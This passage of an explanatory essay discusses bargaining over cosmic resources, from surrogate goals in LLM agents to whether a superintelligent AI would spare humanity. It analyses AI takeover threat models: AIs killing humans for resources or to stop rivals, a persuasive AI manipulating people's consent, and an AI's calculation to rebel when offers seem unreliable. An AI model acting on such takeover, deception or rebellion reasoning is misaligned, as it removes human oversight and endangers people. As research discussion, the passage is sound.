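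People can't easily choose to care about a new thing, so most of the research concerns AI systems that act for them. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether agents built on language models would respond to a threat to burn money as they would to an equally costly threat to harm the person they represented. Across 101 scenarios, instructing the model to do this worked much less well than training it on suitable examples or having it detect a surrogate threat (here, the threat to burn money), translate it into an ordinary one and respond to the translation in a separate step. This last method also had the fewest side effects. The training used GPT-3.5, which is now several years old. The experiment tested only the agents that receive threats, so it gives little evidence about whether real extortionists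 would change their target.

Surrogate goals are a kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change that leaves every party better off no matter how they would otherwise have bargained. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) studies when such changes exist in simple games. However, the Center on Long-Term Risk points out that making conflict less harmful may encourage people to demand more, much as insurance can make people careless. The other parties might then refuse to take part.

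### Limits on the use of a share

A bargain could instead restrict what people do with their shares. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011) proposes such a deal for people who mainly want to reduce suffering. It estimates a 70% chance that settling space would increase total suffering, for instance by spreading wild animals or running simulations of creatures that feel pain. But it expects that attempts to prevent settlement would almost certainly fail, so it recommends letting others settle space in return for safeguards, such as a promise not to spread wildlife or create suffering simulations. The settlers would keep nearly everything they wanted if complying with the safeguards took few resources.

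Opposed parties can compromise by restricting a practice instead of banning it. In one of Tomasik's examples, a company trains robots with a very effective algorithm that makes them suffer, and opponents want to ban it. The two sides agree that the company may use the algorithm only when it can show an ethics committee a clear need. If only a tenth of the uses continued but they brought in most of the profit, the company would keep most of its profit and the opponents would prevent nine-tenths of the suffering.

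The effect of a partial limit depends on how the opponents count. On a linear view, stopping half of the arenas removes half of the harm. On the saturating view with separate counting, stopping half raises the score only from 0.005% to 0.7%, while stopping 90% raises it to 37% and stopping 99% raises it to 90%. People with this view would gain little from a compromise that stops half of the arenas, so they would press for a nearly complete ban.

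They could also offer resources in exchange for one. One millionth of the resources is a thousand times what the owners have, and giving it up would be practically no loss on the saturating view. But extra stars are no use to people who care only about fights they aren't allowed to hold, unless they would accept a substitute. Tomasik suggests that some lovers of wilderness might be content with lifelike robot animals that don't feel pain when predators eat them. Fights between such robots might satisfy some of the arenas' owners. Offering people resources to stop also invites extortion.

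Every limit leaves less room for different ways of life. A single limit may remove little value, but if each of 100 parties could forbid one use of the stars, and each limit made everyone else's share 1% less valuable, they would keep only about 37% of the value (0.99^100). Limits are also harder to check than borders. Tomasik doubts that inspectors sent to a distant galaxy could report reliably, since its inhabitants might destroy them and hide it. He suggests that each galaxy could have a mixture of factions strong enough to monitor one another.

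Majority rule could make limits especially harmful to minorities. Forethought points out that a majority may ban things it doesn't much value even if a minority values them highly. It compares this to most rich countries' bans on distributing psychedelic drugs, which most people don't want but some value greatly, and which arguably do little harm to society. Suppose a minority owns 10% of the stars and wants to fill them with an unfamiliar kind of mind that it thinks is a thousand times as valuable as anything the majority would permit. If the majority bans such minds, the minority keeps all its stars, but its score falls from 10% to 0.01%, the same drop as if it had lost 99.9% of them.

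The majority would lose nothing from the ban, and a vote doesn't require it to consider how much the minority would lose. In a bargain, the majority would have to offer something in return, and a mild distaste for the new minds would not be enough reason to do so. But a rule that nobody may restrict how a share is used without its owner's consent would also protect the arenas.

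## Who gets a share, why it would be given and whether it would last

Even if nobody makes threats or uses a share in ways that others abhor, there may be too many claims. The saturating value used in earlier examples needs 46 billion stars to score 99%, so about two billion such values would use up all 10^20 stars, leaving none for the happiness party. The happiness party could keep 99% of the stars if there were at most about 22 million such values, and all but a millionth if there were at most about 2,000.

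Smaller needs, such as one star per person, leave room for far more claims. But if each of the eight billion people alive had a separate value that needed 46 billion stars, even dividing everything equally would give each value only 12.5 billion stars, for a score of 71%.

### How to count values

The simplest rule would give a share to every value that has at least one supporter. People who love wildlife could then make separate claims for wetlands, forests and reefs, and receive three times as much. People could also invent values to claim more shares. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contains a parable about aliens who care how many stones are in their nests. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the book's website, predicts that at least one person will bring forty-one stones into their house just to show how diverse human values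 are. Many more people would do this if it were enough to claim 46 billion stars.

Weighting each value by its support solves only part of the problem. Under the Nash rule with credences as exponents, counting one theory as two identical theories doesn't change the division. But the division does change if each new theory needs its own stars. Suppose a planner has 60% credence in the linear theory and 40% in a saturating one, and bargaining starts from the worst outcome. The saturating theory gets 226 billion stars. If the planner instead divides the 40% equally among a thousand saturating theories that each need separate stars, each gets 157 billion, and together they get almost 700 times as much as the single theory. A saturating theory's share hardly depends on its credence, which protects unlikely theories but also rewards anyone who can divide one view into many.

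A fixed budget for each person would remove the reward for splitting one's values or inventing new ones, because doing so would bring no extra stars. But it would give many people far more than they could use, and they might have no reason to trade away the surplus. It would also make the division depend on the number of people.

### Voters who can copy themselves

Counting people becomes difficult if some of them are software. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a democracy that gives digital minds the vote, either for moral reasons or because the minds have enough political influence to obtain it. A digital mind could then copy itself to gain votes, or create cheaper minds that meet the voting requirements and share its preferences. After 33 doublings, one mind would have more votes than all the humans alive today. The society would have three options:

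1. It could deny equal votes to some persons, including digital minds whose abilities and experiences match a human's.
2. It could restrict the creation of new persons who would qualify to vote.
3. It could accept that people can buy political power by creating voters, which would waste resources and marginalise anyone who could not or would not pay.

A society that gave each person an equal allotment of stars would face the same choice. It could let people create as many claimants as they had the resources to create, but then those who created the most would get the largest share.

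One version of the first option is to make votes hereditary. Present voters and their children would each start with one vote, and anyone who created a new person would share their own vote with that person. If a mind made 999 copies of itself, each of the thousand would have a thousandth of a vote. Families could no longer gain power by multiplying, and a society could divide stars in the same way. The drawback is that two people with the same needs could have very different shares because one had more relatives.

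Robin Hanson has suggested giving digital minds votes in proportion to the speed at which they run. This would stop people from gaining votes by running many slow, cheap copies, but Bostrom and colleagues point out that it would favour minds that could afford fast computers.

### A low price is not a motive

Even if the claims are few and small enough to all be granted, whoever controls the stars needs a reason to do so. A linear party that cares only about its own use of the stars, and expects nothing in return, has no reason to give up the Sun, however small the loss. If it also values a flourishing Earth, even at 10^-19 of the value it could achieve with all the stars, it will spare the Sun, because it would lose only 10^-20 of that value.

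In a 2024 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky replies to people who expect superintelligent AIs to leave the Earth alone because the solar system has so much else to offer. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would have to leave a hole to keep the Earth sunlit, giving up about 4.5 parts in 10^10 of the Sun's output. For the businessman Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, the same fraction would be $77. Being able to afford that easily doesn't mean Arnault will give a stranger $77.

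Even if Arnault gave away his whole fortune in random gifts of $77, he could make only about 2.2 billion of them, and there are far more ways than that to spend $77. Humanity would therefore need an AI that cared about humans in particular, or had some other reason to keep them alive.

Trade could provide such a reason. Economists have a well-known argument that even a much less productive partner is worth trading with. In Yudkowsky's example, two countries each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia needs 26 hours to make them and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia needs only 25 hours and Sylvania 45, even though Freedonia is faster at making both.

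But the example assumes that both countries' workers will survive. It does not compare the value of their work with the value of the land and food that keep them alive. When cars replaced horses, a horse's labour was often worth less than its hay. An AI would profit from leaving humans their sunlight only if they could use it to produce more of what the AI wanted than the AI could.

Yudkowsky also observes that an AI that wanted to keep humans alive would not need a large solar system to do it. Human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts for everyone, which is about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. An AI with more resources would give up a smaller fraction of them, but the fraction would already be small for an AI confined to one planet.

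Some people hope instead that an AI will be content with a little energy. Yudkowsky replies that companies will keep building more ambitious systems because those are more profitable. He adds that even a lazy AI might create a successor that isn't. His argument is about what the most ambitious AI would do, so it matters even if most AIs want little.

### The dispute over sparing humanity

Soares had made a similar case in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He argues that an AI with no concern for humans would kill them as a side effect of using the Sun's energy, and could use the energy in living things as well. It would also have a reason to remove humans deliberately, since they might build a rival superintelligence. Soares accepts that an AI would spare humans if it cared about them, just as people keep horses they no longer need. But he thinks making an AI care even slightly, in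 a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as giving it good values altogether.

In a reply to the essay, Paul Christiano estimates that an AI would gain between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion of its resources by killing everyone. Most of the gain is time, because keeping the Earth habitable would slow the AI's industrial growth, probably by closer to a month than a year. Ord's figures for the expansion of space give a similar answer. If a million-year delay loses 0.02% of the galaxies, a one-year delay loses about two parts in 10^10, and a one-month delay about one part in 6 × 10^10. Out of 10^20 stars, a one-month delay loses about 1.7 billion, a far larger loss than the Sun itself.

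Keeping humans alive would take so small a share of an AI's resources that even a very weak preference for or against human survival would outweigh it. Christiano argues that such preferences are common in the minds we know. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend more than that on preserving the environment, respecting gods they don't believe in and treating fictional characters well. He expects an AI's preferences to be messy too, and sees no good reason to be confident that none of them would favour the civilisation that created it.

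Christiano still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. He thinks the most likely cause is conflict between AIs, in which each needs to grow quickly to avoid defeat. A fairly weak AI might also kill people to win control, and some AIs might dislike humans or want the Earth for a particular purpose. In these cases, the AI would gain something worth far more to it than a billionth of its resources.

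Soares replied that he had meant only to explain what a completely indifferent AI would do. He thinks an AI is moderately likely to care a little about something resembling humans, but expects it to build an improved imitation instead of keeping the originals. He also allows that humans might survive on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo. The two therefore disagree more about what a weak preference would lead an AI to do than about how many resources sparing humanity would take.

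The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* develops Soares's objection, arguing that an AI's concern for humans would interact with its other preferences, much as people who want to preserve nature might still remove parasites that eat animals alive. Even an AI that wanted "free people getting what they want" might grant reckless wishes until someone wished for everyone's destruction. Or it might count nearly all living things as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. On this view, an AI could care a little about humans without giving them even a small share of what they want.

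The objection is strongest if the AI never asks the people it is trying to help. An AI that gave humans a region of their own and otherwise left them alone would not need to fully understand their interests. But it would have to want to respect their choices, which is more specific than having some preference about humans.

Ryan Greenblatt gives more detailed estimates in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that an AI that had taken over would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, either because it cared about them or because someone else would reward it. He gives a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough to protect humans from industrial expansion. For example, the AI might be so impatient that a month's delay mattered a great deal, or it might be racing against others. It might also never get round to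 such a minor goal, just as human organisations usually neglect tasks that need few resources but are unrelated to their other work.

Together these figures give a roughly 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough. After adding other dangers, including violence during the takeover, Greenblatt expects about half of all people to die, with a 25% chance of extinction. He calls the subject very speculative. The result depends heavily on the chance that an AI would care even a little, which nobody can measure. A commenter who accepts much of his reasoning puts that chance at no more than 10–15%.

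In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects a takeover to cause either relatively few deaths or human extinction. He thinks humans would fight back rather than let industry gradually kill them, so a takeover that harmed many people would probably end in extinction. If he is right, sparing people would also require resources to keep them from resisting.

*Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* proposes a motive that doesn't require an AI to care about humans. The AI might expect to meet aliens or their AIs, or suspect that someone is simulating it, and preserve humans in case these observers treat it according to how it treated its creators. It would have this motive only if it thought such observers were likely enough to exist and to care.

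Survival on a small share would satisfy some human values but not others. As *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* points out, people with only a small part of the universe could never grow to match the AIs that controlled the rest, because a given amount of matter can support only so much computation. The Earth party could be content with that outcome, but the happiness party would have lost nearly everything it wanted.

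### Insurance before anyone knows who will win

People who don't know who will end up in control have a selfish reason to insure themselves by agreeing on shares. Bostrom and colleagues adapt this argument from the philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people choosing the principles of their society from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing what their place in it would be.

Suppose a thousand groups are competing for all the stars, and each pledges to divide 1% of them equally among the others if it wins. Each losing group would get about 10^15 stars, over 20,000 times the number at which the saturating value scores 99%. The table shows how the pledge changes a group's expected score.

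| Chance of winning | Saturating group, no pledge | Saturating group, pledge | Linear group, no pledge | Linear group, pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | almost 100% | 0.01% | 0.011% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | almost 100% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 50% | almost 100% | 50% | 49.5% |
| 99% | 99% | almost 100% | 99% | 98.01% |

Every saturating group gains by signing, even one that is almost sure to win. A linear group with an average chance of winning gains nothing, because what it expects to receive as a loser equals what it expects to give up as a winner. A linear favourite expects to give up more than it receives, so if the favourites are linear, the groups whose signatures matter most would be worse off signing.

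The pledge also affects how hard the groups compete. Bostrom and colleagues warn that rival developers might neglect safety in a race to build superintelligent AI first. A saturating group that will be satisfied whether it wins or loses has little reason to take that risk. Linear groups would still want to win the other 99% of the stars, so a small pledge would not stop them from racing.

The parties might instead agree in advance to divide everything. Suppose a linear group has a 50% chance of winning a race that carries a 10% risk of destroying everything. It can expect 45% of the stars if it races, so it should accept any guaranteed share above that. Linear parties can therefore have a strong reason to avoid a contest, but this group would still require nearly half of the universe. Parties whose returns increase with scale, like Tomasik's agent that wants one enormous brain, may prefer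 the contest even at that risk.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) suggests training AIs to have diminishing returns, so that they would prefer a certain $40 to a 50% chance of $100. If such an AI turned out to have bad goals, people might be able to pay it not to rebel. An AI with the saturating value and a 50% chance of taking over would accept a guaranteed seven billion stars or so, whereas a linear AI would want half of all stars. Even with a 99% chance of success, the saturating AI would accept 46 billion.

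These amounts are enough only if the AI trusts people to keep their side of the deal. If it thinks there is a 5% chance that they will take everything back, no offer is worth more to it than 95% of a guaranteed share that fully satisfies it, and it should rebel once its chance of success is above 95%. A party whose wants can be fully satisfied soon gains more from a more reliable offer than from a larger one.

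Some wants take far fewer resources to satisfy. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that developers needlessly turn a cooperative relationship into an adversarial one when they refuse such wants. It recommends satisfying them as long as the AI isn't caught behaving dangerously and doing so doesn't make the AI less useful or much more ambitious.

### Continuity and unequal power

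Insurance works only if the agreement survives the change it insures against. Bostrom and colleagues therefore value continuity, meaning that the transition should preserve order and avoid unnecessary upheavals in wealth and power. Investors can partly protect themselves by owning a little of everything, but many new companies don't sell shares to the public, and the winners may pull ahead before anyone can invest in them. If the upheaval also destroys property rights, even a perfectly diversified investor may lose everything.

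Some people have more reason than others to want continuity. If people swapped positions at random, today's poor would on average gain and today's rich would lose. But Bostrom and colleagues note that people who favour redistribution for unselfish reasons usually want less inequality, not a new set of rich people.

The case for insurance weakens as it becomes clearer who will win. In the extreme case, which *Stratified Utopia* calls single value dominance, one value has all the power, and no market, bargain or war will divide the stars. In less extreme cases, a weak party can demand at most what the stronger one would lose by fighting, which can still be a lot when resources are vast. If humans could delay a linear AI's expansion by one year, avoiding the delay would be worth up to 20 billion stars to the AI, enough to give the saturating value a score of 86%.

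But this bargaining power is temporary. Once the AI has expanded, humans can no longer delay it, and it has no further reason to let them keep the 20 billion stars. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* notes a similar limit on what humans can gain by making offers to AIs. Even AIs whose preferences take few resources to satisfy are likely to take control once they are vastly more powerful than humanity. In both cases, the weaker side needs something that will still bind the stronger one after the balance of power has changed.

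### Enforcing the agreement

Forethought thinks superintelligent AI could make "iron-clad contracts" possible, so that parties would not need to trust one another. For example, groups might build an AI that could not break its commitments and have it protect every share. It would need to be stronger than any party that might attack, so the safety of the shares would depend on whether its builders had made it correctly.

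Bostrom and colleagues discuss a related arrangement, a singleton, in which one decision-making agency at the top of the world order can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. They consider it as a way to avert catastrophes that rival states could not prevent. A singleton could also guarantee that a billion small owners kept their stars, but those owners would have no protection if it withdrew the guarantee.

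People might also lose their shares without anyone breaking the rules. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader", an AI that could talk almost anyone into almost any deal. If the Earth party signed away the Sun after a conversation with such an AI, the signature would be poor evidence that the deal was good for the party. Bostrom and colleagues suggest treating consent as valid only if the person had an equally capable AI adviser, or if an AI guardian approved the deal.

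Without an enforcer, the owners would have to defend themselves. *Stratified Utopia* suggests that this might be easy if defence takes far fewer resources than attack, since people who care about the Earth could fortify it. But the holder of one star may face neighbours with billions. If defenders could hold out against attackers with up to a thousand times their resources, the owner of a billion stars would be safe only from attackers with a trillion or fewer. Small owners would probably need to defend one another, and each would have a reason to help, since an attacker who took one share easily could go on to the next.

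The protection also has to last. If a settlement had a 0.1% chance of collapsing in each century, it would have less than a one-in-20,000 chance of surviving for a million years. For a 90% chance of lasting a billion years, the risk would have to be about one in 100 million per century. Goals that can be achieved once and for all, such as making a discovery, depend much less on the settlement lasting than a goal like keeping the Earth habitable.

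### Changing values

A bargain that satisfies everyone today may not satisfy them later. People who once wanted only the Earth might come to want distant galaxies, and *Stratified Utopia* warns that they would then try to capture those galaxies if contracts were unenforceable. The galaxies' owners might also start to care about the Earth.

Forethought expects reflection to make values diverge. It compares people who agree morally today to walkers who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions. They are still close together after ten metres, but they will be far apart after a hundred miles. If people can redesign their own minds, their values may change much more.

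Locking in everyone's values would make the agreement more stable, but it would also preserve any mistakes in them. The agreement could instead fix only the boundaries between shares and let the owners of each share change their values as they like. This works while their new values concern only their own share, but fails if they come to object to what happens in someone else's, or if a satiable value becomes linear. A settlement could keep some stars in reserve for such changes, although no reserve would be large enough to satisfy many new linear values.

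### Eudaimonians and Locusts

Competition could undermine sharing even if nobody's values changed. Forethought warns that evolutionary forces, rather than anyone's choices, might determine the long-term future. If civilisations that spend resources on anything except growth fall behind, the generous ones may end up with almost nothing to share.

Carl Shulman has tested this worry with two imaginary civilisations that start to settle an empty universe at the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people who lead rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible. The Locusts need not win by spending everything on expansion, because the Eudaimonians can do the same until they reach the most distant galaxies within range, and only then start to create happy lives.

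The Eudaimonians' probes would have to carry instructions about what to do later. A probe already needs a huge store of technical and astronomical information, so these instructions might add only a billionth to it. Because the rest of the probe weighs far more than its memory, Shulman estimates that the extra load might slow it by one part in a trillion. Over ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light year behind the Locusts, which would matter less than chance differences in the distances between stars.

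In an endless universe, even that disadvantage would eventually be decisive, because the faster probes would surround the slower ones and take everything beyond them. The expansion of space prevents this by limiting the race to several billion light years. Probes can also compare copies of their digital instructions and correct errors, which makes the instructions much easier to preserve than genes, so the Eudaimonians need not evolve into Locusts on the way.

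The Locusts might burn whole star systems to gain a little speed. The Eudaimonians would have to match them early on, when a small lead could decide who got many later systems. As the universe filled up, there would be less left to win, and the Eudaimonians could use their stars to support happy lives instead. The argument is weaker if settled systems need constant defence, because the Eudaimonians might then have to divert those resources to weapons.

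An agreement to share would add little to this burden. The probes could carry its terms or receive them later by radio. Even if the Eudaimonians spent an extra month making sure their home planet stayed habitable, a rival elsewhere travelling near the speed of light would gain only a twelfth of a light year on them.

A month's delay matters much more between rivals who start in the same place. Christiano points out that an AI that grows a few days faster than its competitors may capture a much larger share of the total, even though the group would lose almost nothing if they all delayed. Two AIs on Earth that both slightly preferred to spare humanity might each refuse to slow down for fear of losing to the other. They could avoid this by agreeing to slow down together, if each could check that the other had done so.
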